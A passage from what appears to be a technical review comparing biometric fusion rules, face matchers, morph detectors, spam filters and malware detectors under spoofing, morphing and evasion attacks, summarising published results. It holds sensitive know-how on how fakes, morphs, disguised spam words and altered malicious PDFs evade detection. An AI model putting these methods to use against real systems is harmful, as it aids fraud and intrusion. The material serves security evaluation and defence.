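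Akhtar then simulated fakes of varying quality. An attack strength *α* of 0 means the fake scores no better than the impostor's own trait, and 1 means it is a perfect copy. For fake fingerprints, the order of the eight rules was the same at every strength. For fake faces, the order changed at a strength of 0.5, both at a FAR of 1% and at the stricter setting. The Bayesian rule ranked first below 0.5, and the extended LLR from 0.5 upwards. The ranks of the weighted sum and weighted product hardly changed, while those of the other rules changed drastically.

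An engineer who expects crude fake faces would therefore choose the Bayesian rule, and one who expects good ones would choose the extended LLR. Akhtar suggests one of the two weighted rules for an engineer who doesn't know which to expect, because neither ever ranks very low.

The simulation predicted the order of the rules better than their error rates. It ranked all eight rules correctly for both kinds of fake. But at the strength that best fitted the silicone fingerprints, it predicted an acceptance rate of 78% for the LLR at a FAR of 1%, while the real rate was 60%.

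### A model of imperfect fakes

A single attack strength treats all fakes of one type as equally good. In practice, some latex fingerprints score hardly better than a stranger's finger while others are nearly perfect. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, allow for this with the model

*S*_F = *α S*_G + (1 − *α*) *S*_I.

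*S*_F is the simulated score of a fake. *S*_G is a score drawn at random from genuine attempts, and *S*_I is one drawn from ordinary impostor attempts. The weight *α* is drawn from a beta distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If *S*_G is 0.8 and *S*_I is 0.2, the fake scores 0.26 when *α* is 0.1 and 0.74 when *α* is 0.9.

To fit the model, a researcher needs scores from real fakes of the type in question. Let *m*_F, *m*_G and *m*_I be the mean scores of fakes, genuine users and impostors, and let *v*_F, *v*_G and *v*_I be the variances. Then

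*μ* = (*m*_F − *m*_I) / (*m*_G − *m*_I)

*σ*² = [ *v*_F − *μ*²*v*_G − (1 − *μ*)²*v*_I ] / [ *v*_G + *v*_I + (*m*_G − *m*_I)² ].

Biggio and colleagues measure an attack's impact by the probability that *α* exceeds 0.5. They sorted the fakes in their data into six groups.

| Type of fake | *μ* | *σ* | Chance that *α* exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints in alginate, and an older silicone set | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.28% |
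| Fingerprints in gelatin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Fingerprints in latex, and a newer silicone set | 0.40 | 0.26 | 36% |
| Users' personal photographs, and 3D masks | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Printed photographs | 0.78 | 0.19 | 90% |
| Photographs on a laptop screen | 0.91 | 0.11 | 99% |

Latex fingerprints and personal photographs have nearly the same mean, but more than a third of the simulated latex fingerprints pass the halfway mark, while almost none of the photographs do. A model with a constant *α* could not represent that difference.

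The fitted values depended mainly on the type of fake and changed little between sensors and matchers. A designer could therefore estimate the effect of latex fingerprints on a new system, without making any, by combining *μ* and *σ* from the table with the system's genuine and impostor scores.

Biggio and colleagues tested the model on two collections of fakes that they had not used to build it. One contained copies of 500 fingers in materials such as Ecoflex, Playdoh and gelatin. The other contained videos of 50 people and three kinds of fake face, including photographs with the eyes cut out so the attacker could blink. They simulated attacks across the full range of impact, and the real error curves almost always fell within the band of simulated curves. This is a lenient test, because the band runs from attacks with almost no effect to near-perfect copies.

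Their simulation of the strongest known attacks gives a stricter one. For fake fingerprints, its predicted acceptance rates for ten fusion rules were all within nine percentage points of the real rates, and it ranked the rules almost correctly. For fake faces, it predicted acceptance rates of 31–58%, but the real rates were 3–19%. The new fake faces were much weaker than the laptop photographs on which the prediction was based. The rule predicted to do best against fake faces did worst.

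### Planning for perfect fakes can backfire

Assuming perfect fakes gives the designer a cautious estimate of the risk without having to make any fakes. For Akhtar's laptop photographs, the estimate was also accurate. At a FAR of 1%, the LLR accepted 1.2% of the actual photographs and 1.4% of the simulated perfect fakes. The corresponding figures were 65% and 95% for latex fingerprints, and 21% and 97% for silicone ones, where the assumption overstated the risk more than fourfold.

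An overestimate can lead a designer to choose or build a worse rule. Biggio and colleagues compared ten rules on the two new collections, with every rule set to reject 2% of genuine users.

| Fusion rule | FAR | Fake fingerprints accepted | Fake faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-SVM | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Weighted sum | 0.0% | 25.8% | 13.2% |
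| α-LLR | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| LLR | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| SVM | 0.0% | 42.0% | 5.5% |
| Uniform LLR | 0.1% | 47.4% | 5.2% |
| Extended LLR | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |

Biggio and colleagues trained the support vector machine (SVM) on ordinary genuine and impostor scores. For the α-SVM and α-LLR, they added fakes simulated with their own model. The uniform LLR assumes a fake is equally likely to produce any score, and the minimum rule uses the lower score.

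Six rules have a FAR of 0.0%, but they accept between 17.9% and 42.0% of fake fingerprints. As with Bustard and colleagues' two face systems, the ordinary test doesn't show which design is safer. All the rules here reject the same share of genuine users, so the differences can't come from one rule being stricter than another.

The extended LLR, which assumes perfect fakes, does worse than the ordinary LLR in all three columns. This is probably because it was designed to score down an excellent fingerprint paired with a poor face, a combination that some genuine users also produce. To avoid rejecting too many of them, the operator has to loosen the threshold, which lets in more attempts with middling fingerprint scores, and real fakes often score in that range. The α-LLR differs from the extended LLR only in using a more realistic description of fakes, and it accepts 31.9% of the fake fingerprints,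 compared with 49.8% for the extended LLR.

For fake fingerprints, the standard deviations between runs were 12 to 28 percentage points, so the 12-point gap between the LLR and the extended LLR is suggestive but not conclusive.

The minimum rule is also less secure than it looks. It requires both traits to score well, and in the invented example it would give the impostor with one fake a score of only 0.2. But many genuine users have one poor score, so an operator who wants to reject only 2% of them has to set the threshold very low, and over half of the fake fingerprints then get through.

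The choice of rule also depends on how often each attack occurs. Biggio and colleagues assumed that half of all impostors use no fake, a quarter fake the fingerprint and a quarter fake the face. Under this mix, the α-SVM did best in their simulation. With the real fakes, the product rule did best, accepting 7.1% of all impostor attempts, compared with 9.3% for the α-SVM. If every fake were a fingerprint, the α-SVM would do best.

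### Ignoring the odd score out

A system with more than two scores can use a rule that ignores a single unusual one. Suppose a system checks four fingerprints and a face, and an impostor has one fake that scores 0.8 while the other four traits score 0.2. The fake raises the average from 0.2 to 0.32, but the median, or middle score, stays at 0.2. With three such fakes, the median rises to 0.8 and the rule no longer protects the system.

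In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (2016), Wild, Radu and colleagues tested this kind of system with actual spoof samples and 85 virtual users.

| Fusion rule | EER with no fakes | EER with one fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 2.32% |
| Median | 0.42% | 0.87% |

In these measurements, the ranking by ordinary error reverses under attack. The gap in the ordinary test is small, and Wild and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is partly due to the size of the dataset. With one fake, the product rule had an EER of 3.35%, worse than the sum rule, although it was safer in the invented example.

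The face was the weaker point in this system. The sum rule's EER rose to 7.33% when the single fake was always a face, compared with 1.19% when it was always a fingerprint. Wild and colleagues used a commercial face matcher, and each fingerprint contributed only one of five scores. They warn that the face images were of poor quality, which may have affected the result.

They tried adding liveness detection, software that estimates whether a sample comes from a live person. Rejecting an attempt whenever any of its five samples looked fake gave an error rate of about 22%, because every extra sample was another chance to reject a genuine user by mistake. Combining the liveness and match scores, and dropping samples far from the median, gave an EER of 0.47% with no fakes and kept it below 2% however many of the five samples were fake.

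All of these attacks are fixed. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on their face and iris system, using match scores to improve artificial templates. It broke into all 170 accounts under each of four fusion rules, but it needed more comparisons for some rules than for others. At a FAR of 0.1%, the sum rule took an average of about 5,200 comparisons to defeat. The maximum rule, which uses whichever score is higher, took about 7,600, even though its EER was worse, at 1.17% compared with 0.83%. They suggest the maximum rule where resistance to this attack matters more than ordinary accuracy. It would be a poor choice against somebody holding up a good photograph, because one high score is enough to get in.

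## Accurate face recognition and its acceptance of photographs, masks and morphs

In the combined systems that Akhtar tested, a fake did the most harm when it fooled the more accurate matcher. Several researchers have made a similar claim about individual face matchers, that those better at recognising people accept more fakes. This order reverses in some tests with photographs and morphs (images blended from two people), but not with silicone masks. Most of the accurate matchers accept nearly every good photograph, so they differ little in how many they accept.

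### Why accuracy might help an attacker

A face matcher has to recognise people in bad light, at an angle and through different cameras, so its designers train it to ignore these differences. Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel (2018), in *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks*, argue that this ability makes a matcher vulnerable to fakes. A photograph of the victim on a phone screen differs from the live face largely in lighting and image quality.

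An older method, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), makes the step explicit. It describes each enrolment image as

*μ* = *m* + *Ux* + *Dz*,

where *m* is an average face, *Ux* is the effect of that session's conditions, such as lighting, and *Dz* is what is specific to the person. ISV estimates these parts, discards *Ux* and stores *m* + *Dz*. If showing a face on a screen changes the image in much the same way as a change of lighting, a matcher that discards the one will discard the other. Neural networks learn a similar tolerance from many photographs of each person.

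This explanation is plausible, but the studies below compare finished matchers that differ in many ways at once, so they can't isolate the cause.

### Photographs and replayed videos

In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested three neural networks (FaceNet, LightCNN and VGG-Face), ISV and a commercial product, ROC-SDK, with printed photographs and with photographs and videos shown on screens. The table combines three datasets. The strict threshold targets a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, and the looser one targets the equal error rate (EER). They set both using a separate group of people, so the measured rates differ slightly from the targets.

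| Matcher | Strict: FAR, FRR | Strict: fakes accepted | Looser: FAR, FRR | Looser: fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.0%, 0.5% | 99.8% | 0.1%, 0.5% | 99.9% |
| LightCNN | 0.5%, 1.7% | 99.6% | 1.0%, 1.4% | 99.8% |
| VGG-Face | 0.0%, 3.8% | 92.7% | 0.3%, 2.0% | 97.0% |
| ROC-SDK | 0.1%, 6.7% | 84.5% | 5.0%, 4.8% | 87.8% |
| ISV | 0.5%, 45.0% | 36.1% | 9.9%, 4.7% | 94.4% |

At the strict threshold, the order reverses completely. FaceNet has the lowest ordinary error and accepts the most fakes, while ISV has the highest ordinary error and accepts the fewest. But ISV's false reject rate (FRR) is 45%, so it keeps out fakes largely because it rejects so many faces, real or fake. Mohammadi and colleagues say that a system with such a high FRR would not be useful in practice.

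The comparison is fairer with VGG-Face at the strict threshold and the last two matchers at the looser one, because all three then reject between 3.8% and 4.8% of genuine attempts. On these settings, ISV does worse than VGG-Face on every measure, including fakes. ROC-SDK still accepts fewer fakes than VGG-Face (87.8% against 92.7%) despite accepting far more ordinary impostors, but both accept roughly nine fakes in ten. ROC-SDK also failed to process some images, and Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that it screens out poor-quality ones. If so, its advantage may come from that screening rather than from how it compares faces.

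The gap between FaceNet and LightCNN is too small to rank them. The confidence intervals are narrow because they treat 3,220 attack samples as independent, but the samples show only 47 people.

The three networks accept fakes about as often as they accept genuine users. At the strict threshold, FaceNet accepts 99.5% of genuine attempts and 99.8% of fakes, and VGG-Face accepts 96.2% of genuine attempts and 92.7% of fakes. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021), a study of people with and without face coverings, also found similar acceptance rates for fakes and genuine users with three matchers at a FAR of 1%. These matchers treat a good photograph much like any other picture of the victim, so a matcher that recognises more pictures of the victim will tend to accept more fakes.

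### Silicone masks and make-up

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the same three networks on silicone masks of six people. A special-effects company made the masks for about $4,000 each. The last column repeats the results for photographs and replays.

| Matcher | Average of FAR and FRR in the mask test | Masks accepted | Photographs and replays accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.0% | 22.6% | 99.9% |
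| LightCNN | 3.3% | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| VGG-Face | 3.9% | 57.9% | 97.0% |

Here the most accurate of the three matchers accepts the fewest fakes, so choosing by an ordinary test would have selected the safest one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the masks were less realistic than the photographs, which would fit the proposed mechanism. A photograph reproduces the victim's features almost exactly, but a mask may change their shape, and an accurate matcher should detect the change.

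Six masks are too few to support a firm conclusion. The thresholds were also set using the same data that produced the results. FaceNet made no errors in the ordinary test, so a range of thresholds would have done equally well there while accepting different numbers of masks.

*Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) shows how much the threshold matters when attackers use make-up to look like somebody else. All the figures are for one matcher.

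| FAR | FRR | Make-up attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 17.1% |

Two studies that used this matcher at different thresholds could report attack success rates of 2% and 17%. An operator who lowered the FAR from 1% to 0.01% would stop most of these attacks and reject only about one more genuine attempt in 2,000.

### Morphs

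A morph blends photographs of two people so that a matcher will accept either of them as the person shown. Typically, one of them applies for a passport with the morph and the other travels on that passport. The simplest morphing programs mark points such as the corners of the eyes on both faces, warp the faces until the points line up, and average the pixels.

Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested five matchers at a FAR of 0.1%. The table gives results for morphs made by one landmark program, with the morph as the stored photograph. The accuracy figures are for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark. The morphs combine faces from the FRLL, FERET and FRGC collections.

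| Matcher | Accuracy quoted for LFW | FRLL morphs accepted | FERET morphs accepted | FRGC morphs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 83.3% | 41.1% | 6.9% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 59.8% | 34.6% | 11.9% |
| VGG-Face | 98.95% | 39.7% | 22.0% | 5.5% |
| Gabor | not given | 87.2% | 66.6% | 7.1% |
| ISV | not given | 59.8% | 44.8% | 4.2% |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that more accurate matchers are more vulnerable. FaceNet does accept more of these morphs than VGG-Face in all three collections. The other matchers fit the claim less well. Gabor and ISV, older methods used as baselines, both accept more FERET morphs than any of the networks, and ArcFace accepts more FRGC morphs than FaceNet.

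The accuracy figures are also a weak basis for ranking, because they come from different photographs and possibly from a different program. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the original FaceNet, which scored 99.63%, was never released, and that the open-source version they used scored 99.2%. If Sarkar's team used a similar version, their FaceNet was probably a little less accurate than ArcFace.

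The team's follow-up, *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022), compared these morphs with ones from neural networks that generate faces. One such network, StyleGAN2, made more realistic pictures, but the matchers accepted at most 2.7% of its FERET morphs as stored photographs, apparently because they treated each blend as a third person. When the team adjusted the images to preserve both identities, FaceNet's acceptance rate rose from 1.6% to 32.9%.

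NIST's comparison is better because it measures FRR and morph acceptance at the same threshold, where FAR is 0.01%. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) picked out four algorithms.

| Algorithm | FRR on ordinary photographs | Morphs accepted for both people |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | under 1% | 24% |
| visteam_003 | 1.2% | 39% |
| tinkoff-001 | 2.4% | 11% |
| visteam_001 | 11.2% | 4.8% |

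At equal FAR, the visteam_003 algorithm rejects fewer genuine users than visteam_001 but accepts more morphs. The slides label visteam_003 "generic" and visteam_001 "morph resistant". But visteam_001 rejects one genuine user in nine, so part of its resistance may be strictness, as with ISV. Compared with visteam_003, the cybercore algorithm both rejects fewer genuine users and accepts fewer morphs, so lower ordinary error does not always mean accepting more morphs.

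### Why a morph can match two people

Most current matchers compare two photographs by the angle between their feature vectors. In an idealised example, two strangers' vectors are 90° apart, and the vector of their morph lies halfway between, 45° from each. A matcher that accepts any pair within 70° will match the morph to both people.

A less accurate matcher sometimes places strangers only 50° apart. To reach the same FAR, its operator might have to set the limit at 40°, which rejects the morph along with many genuine users whose photos match poorly that day. This difference in limits would make accurate matchers accept more morphs even if they were no more tolerant of fakes.

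The relation isn't inevitable. If an accurate matcher kept photographs of the same person within 35° of each other, the operator could set the limit at 40° instead of 70° without rejecting any genuine user. Testing against random strangers gives the operator no reason to do so, because a 70° limit already keeps them out, but testing against twins and morphs would. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that NIST hopes the morph problem may go away if developers learn to tell twins apart.

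In 2020, NIST's Mei Ngan called it fair to say that more accurate algorithms were more vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. Ngan's 2026 update showed that, over seven years, leading developers' algorithms had come to miss far fewer genuine matches but had become little or no less vulnerable to morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation, with results updated in January 2026, still plots missed matches against morph vulnerability, so a buyer can look for an algorithm that does well on both.

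### Current matchers and injected deepfakes

*Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) tested four modern matchers on morphs from six programs. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the matchers accepted an average of 87–93% of the digital morphs. When the morphs were printed and scanned, as happens in some passport applications, the matchers accepted 93–96%. CurricularFace accepted the most digital morphs and the fewest printed ones, so the ranking of the matchers depends on which form the attacker uses. The study doesn't give each matcher's ordinary error rate, so it can't show whether matchers that make fewer ordinary errors accept more morphs.

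In this test, ArcFace accepted 96% of the digital morphs from one landmark-based program, compared with 60% in Sarkar's test, although both teams started from the FRLL faces and used the same nominal FAR. Paulo and colleagues set the threshold on LFW, while Sarkar's team set it on FRLL. The two tests may also have used different versions of ArcFace and the morphing software.

Attackers can also feed a deepfake, a computer-made video with the victim's face, directly into the image stream, bypassing the camera. Korshunov and Marcel (2019), in *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing*, found that VGG-Face accepted 85.62% of face-swap videos and FaceNet, the more accurate network, again accepted more, at 95.00%. *Vulnerability of Automatic Identity Recognition to Audio-Visual Deepfakes* (2023) measures deepfakes the same way as photographs and masks, by counting how many get past a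 matcher whose accuracy on real videos is already known.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, distinguishes these attacks by what a defender has to check. A presentation attack requires checking whether a real person is in front of the camera, while an injection requires checking whether the images came from a trusted camera, and the matcher does not check either.

### The case for a separate detector

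The strongest defence of accurate matchers is that they are right to recognise a photograph of Alice as Alice. A matcher should recognise identity, and a separate detector should decide whether the image is fake. Grother likewise shows attack detection as a component separate from face comparison. On this view, an engineer who picks a worse matcher because it accepts fewer photographs is relying on its recognition errors for security.

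The arithmetic supports this when the detector is good. If a matcher accepts a share *S* of fakes, the detector misses a share *d*, and their mistakes are independent, together they accept a share *S* × *d* of fakes. Suppose the detector misses 2% of fakes and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users.

| Matcher at the strict threshold | Fakes accepted alone | Fakes accepted with the detector | Genuine users rejected with the detector |
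|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| ROC-SDK | 84.5% | 1.7% | 7.6% |

Adding the detector shrinks the gap between the matchers from 15 percentage points to 0.3, which makes FaceNet the obvious choice. But if the detector missed 90% of some new kind of fake, the two matcher-detector pairs would accept 90% and 76% of those fakes, and the choice of matcher would matter again.

The division works best when the detector can use evidence that the matcher doesn't need. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a thermal camera costing about $500, because silicone masks look very different from live skin in thermal images. A thermal camera doesn't help against an injected video, which bypasses it. It also fails against a morphed passport, because the traveller at the gate is a live person showing their own face.

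### How a good matcher and a good detector can make a poor pair

A detector that misses fewer fakes can still leave a system less secure. Suppose a tester presents 50 good fakes and 50 crude ones to a matcher and two detectors.

| | Good copies | Crude copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the matcher | 50 | 10 |
| Missed by detector X | 10 | 0 |
| Missed by detector Y | 0 | 20 |

Detector X misses 10 fakes, and the matcher accepts all of them. Detector Y misses 20 crude copies, but the matcher accepts only a fifth of those, so about four get through. A team that chose between them using the detectors' test results alone would pick X, because it misses half as many fakes.

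Printing and scanning has a similar effect on real morph detectors. Paulo and colleagues tested eight detectors that examine a single photograph, all trained only on digital images.

| Detector | EER on digital images | EER after printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.06% | 7.27% |
| FD-MAD | 5.10% | 77.51% |
| OrthoMAD | 8.70% | 32.78% |
| Inception-MAD | 9.66% | 31.25% |
| MADation, smaller version | 11.89% | 53.56% |
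| MADation, larger version | 11.95% | 35.59% |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | 12.83% | 36.83% |
| PCA-MAD | 26.82% | 60.03% |

FD-MAD falls from second place to last. It relies on fine patterns in the image, which the printer's dots and the scanner disturb. Matchers rely more on the broad structure of the face, which survives, so a printed morph can evade the detector and still match both people. An EER above 50% means the detector tends to score morphs as more genuine than real photographs.

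Paulo and colleagues tested the matchers and detectors separately, but their results imply a minimum share of morphs that would get past some pairs. MagFace accepts about 96% of the printed and scanned morphs, and FD-MAD misses about 78% at its EER. At least about 74% would get past both, even if their errors overlapped as little as possible. When a matcher accepts nearly every morph, the pair's security against morphs depends almost entirely on the detector.

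At a border, a detector can also compare the passport photograph with a live picture of the traveller. Grother expects this to work better on unfamiliar kinds of morph, because the detector can analyse identity instead of traces left by a particular program. *Face Re-morphing* (2026), for example, blends the two pictures and measures how a face matcher's similarity score changes. Because this kind of detector relies on the matcher's scores, its mistakes may not be independent of the matcher's.

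Ngan and colleagues reported in 2022 that, on 323 handmade morphs, the best two-picture detector missed 36% when it wrongly flagged 1% of real photographs, while the best single-picture detector missed 95%. By 2026, according to Biometric Update, a leading two-picture detector missed about 28% of morphs at the same false alarm rate. Ngan and Grother write in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* (2025) that some detectors now appear accurate enough to be useful.

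False alarms limit how operators can use morph detectors. If 100 of a million travellers carried morphed passports, a detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags about 1% of genuine photographs would catch 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest people. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Ngan and colleagues also list, as a countermeasure, taking the photograph at the passport office so that applicants cannot submit a morph, as Norway and Sweden do.

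## Spam filters and malware detectors

Every spam message comes from somebody who wants it to get through, so spam filters have no equivalent of the random impostor who isn't trying to be accepted. An ordinary test of a spam filter or malware detector therefore already uses attacks, though not attacks aimed at that particular program.

### Ordinary tests use attacks on other systems

A tester usually trains a spam filter on part of a collection of spam and legitimate mail, then measures its errors on the rest. The share of held-out spam that gets through corresponds to the false accept rate (FAR) in biometrics. The share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks, its false alarm rate, corresponds to the false reject rate (FRR). Papers on spam and malware call a false alarm a "false positive", but biometric papers often use that term for an accepted impostor.

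Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, call unmodified malware from such a collection a "zero-effort" attack. The name fits only loosely. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, found that the makers of some malicious PDFs in a public archive had deliberately malformed them to confuse the software that reads such files. Their effort was aimed at the security products of their day. Held-out malware is thus a mixture of zero-effort and fixed attacks, and an ordinary test lacks adaptive ones.

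### Changing words in spam

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) compared eight spam filters on TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They used the first 20,000 emails in order of arrival, training the filters on the first half and testing them on the second. Each filter checked which words from a fixed list appeared in an email and added up their weights. Four filters were linear support vector machines (SVMs) and four used logistic regression, another way of choosing the weights. The word lists had 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 entries.

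The measure was the area under the ROC curve for false alarm rates from 0 to 10%. A perfect filter scores 0.1 and one that misses all spam scores 0.

In the attack, the spammer knows every weight in the filter and may change up to a set number of words per email, either adding words typical of legitimate mail or disguising words typical of spam. The attack is adaptive because the spammer chooses the most damaging changes for each filter.

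All eight filters performed very similarly when the attacker changed no words. As the attacker changed more words, their scores fell at very different rates, reaching zero at 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter. Logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead throughout. It was about as accurate as the others on ordinary mail, so the attack revealed a difference between similarly accurate filters but did not reverse their ranking. Bustard and colleagues found the same pattern with faces and irises.

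Biggio and colleagues did find that the ranking reversed under attack in another example, a detector that learns what normal web traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. The attacker plants data packets in the training set. The researchers compared two values of *γ*, a setting that controls how closely the detector fits individual training packets. With clean training data, *γ* = 0.5 performed slightly better than *γ* = 0.01, but it performed worse once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker. Performance with *γ* = 0.01 hardly changed until that share passed 30%.

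At the higher setting, the detector treats anything very close to a training packet as normal, even if the attacker planted that packet. The measured ranking of the settings on clean data reversed under attack, though the difference on clean data was small and the attacker needs access to the training data.

### Two filters with different weights

One spam filter can outperform another on ordinary mail but do worse after spammers change a few words. Suppose, for example, that ten words are common in spam. Filter A gives "lottery" and "winner" a weight of 5 each and ignores the other eight. It blocks any email that scores at least 5, so either word is enough. Filter B gives all ten words a weight of 1 and blocks any email that scores at least 4. Both filters block 1% of legitimate mail.

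Of 100 spam emails, 98 contain "lottery" or "winner", and 95 contain both. Out of all ten words, 30 emails contain eight, 30 contain seven, 20 contain six, 10 contain five, 4 contain four, and 6 contain fewer than four. The spammer can disguise words but needs to keep the rest of the message.

| Words disguised | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 94 |
| 1 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 |
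| 3 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Filter A catches a few more ordinary spam emails than Filter B because it relies on the two most informative words, but a spammer who knows the weights needs to disguise only those two. Filter B's performance degrades gradually as the spammer disguises more words.

The same reasoning applies to any filter that adds up weights. Changing *K* words can lower the score by at most the sum of the *K* largest weights in absolute value. If no weight exceeds *c* in absolute value and an email scores *m* above the threshold, the spammer must change more than *m*/*c* words. Lowering *c* helps only if the largest weights shrink relative to the others, since dividing every weight and the threshold by ten would change no decisions. In the example, each filter's weights add up to 10.

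### Bounded weights in an Android malware detector

Demontis and colleagues applied this idea to Drebin, which inspects Android apps without running them. Drebin turns each app into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission, and a linear SVM adds up their weights. The data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. The researchers kept the 10,000 most informative features and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

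They compared three main versions: the standard SVM, an average of 50 SVMs trained on different subsets of the data and features, and an SVM with an upper and a lower bound on every weight. On unmodified malware, the averaged SVMs did best, detecting over 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The standard SVM came next, and the bounded SVM was slightly behind.

The bounded SVM withstood attack far better than the standard and averaged SVMs. When the attacker knew all the weights, detection fell to 60% after two feature changes for the standard SVM and after 15 for the bounded one. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, although 15 is only 7.5 times 2. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 in the averaged SVMs and 0.5 in the bounded one, so their ranking under attack matches the formula's prediction.

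The standard SVM did slightly better than the bounded SVM on ordinary malware but much worse under attack. The bounded SVM had one advantage, because its designers chose the bounds partly by simulating the same kind of attack on their training data. But the attack used each version's own weights to choose the most damaging changes, so the standard SVM's loss was not due to an attack tailored only to it.

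A fixed attack revealed much less. The researchers ran malware through a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying. Detection stayed at 90% or more for every version, at the same false alarm rate.

Bounding the weights also stops helping once an attacker has made enough changes to a malicious app. Its features then look almost the same as those of harmless apps, and no choice of weights can separate them. At that point, a designer would need features that are harder to change.

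### Altered malware must still work

The Drebin attack changed lists of features, and nobody built the corresponding apps. A real attacker has to turn a file *e* into a file *e′* that meets two conditions:

- the detector judges the features of *e′* to be harmless;
- *e′* still does the damage that *e* did.

A feature-space attack edits a file's features directly, usually with a limit on the total change. The limit is meant to approximate the requirement that the file still work, but it can be too loose or too strict. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of adding an object to a PDF, which makes the file larger. An attack that adds the object and reduces the recorded file size may produce features that no real file could have. Other changes alter many features without affecting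 the program's behaviour, and a strict limit would wrongly exclude them.

A tester overstates the danger by counting broken files as successes, and understates it by forbidding too many changes. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier studies often let the attacker only add content, on the assumption that removing anything would break the malware.

Their own test began with 500 real malicious PDFs that two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, both caught. PDFrate is a random forest that examines a file's content and metadata, and Hidost is an SVM that examines the file's structure. A program altered the PDFs at random, used the targeted detector's scores to choose which versions to develop further, and opened each version on an isolated computer to check that it still behaved maliciously.

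Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion and reported over 99.9% accuracy. In their own test, the strongest imitation attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But against both detectors, Xu and colleagues' program found a working version of each of the 500 files that evaded detection. It took under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost.

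They then tested each detector on the files made to evade the other. Of the 500 files made to evade Hidost, 388 also evaded PDFrate, but only two of the 500 made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost. A tester who had only these files would have estimated the attack success rate at 0.4% against Hidost and 78% against PDFrate, when the adaptive attack's success rate was 100% against both.

Tong and colleagues later found a flaw in the software, which had fed Hidost the wrong features. When they repeated the attack with the flaw fixed, it failed on 16% of the files, so the original Hidost was highly vulnerable, but not to every file. The flaw may also have affected the second-hand results. It might help explain why Hidost recognised only 502 of 1,384 unaltered candidates when Xu and colleagues were choosing their 500 files, while PDFrate recognised 1,378. PDFrate also had the advantage of training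 on files from the same archive.

### Do attacks on features predict attacks with real files?

Tong and colleagues tested this on four PDF detectors. One, SL2013, is the version of Hidost that Xu and colleagues had attacked, and the detector listed below as Hidost is its successor. The other two are SVM versions of PDFrate. One uses the measured values of 135 features, and the other uses only whether each value is zero.

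On ordinary files, all four detectors had an area under the ROC curve of about 99.9%, where 100% is perfect. The researchers then ran the corrected attack on 100 malicious files. They also retrained the detectors in three ways and attacked them again. The table shows the percentage of files for which the attack failed.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on altered files | Retrained on altered features | Retrained on altered features, with essential ones fixed |
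|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate, measured values | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFrate, zero or not | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

The original detectors performed almost equally on ordinary files, but the attack failed on 2% to 100% of the files, depending on the detector. The two versions of PDFrate, which differ only in how they record the same features, were at opposite ends of that range.

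Retraining on feature-space attacks worked fully for PDFrate but only partly for SL2013 and Hidost, the two detectors that examine a file's structure. The simulated attacks on those two changed features that a real attacker has to leave alone. Tong and colleagues therefore identified "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. Eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved. Keeping the conserved features fixed during the simulated attacks removed most of the shortfall for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost.

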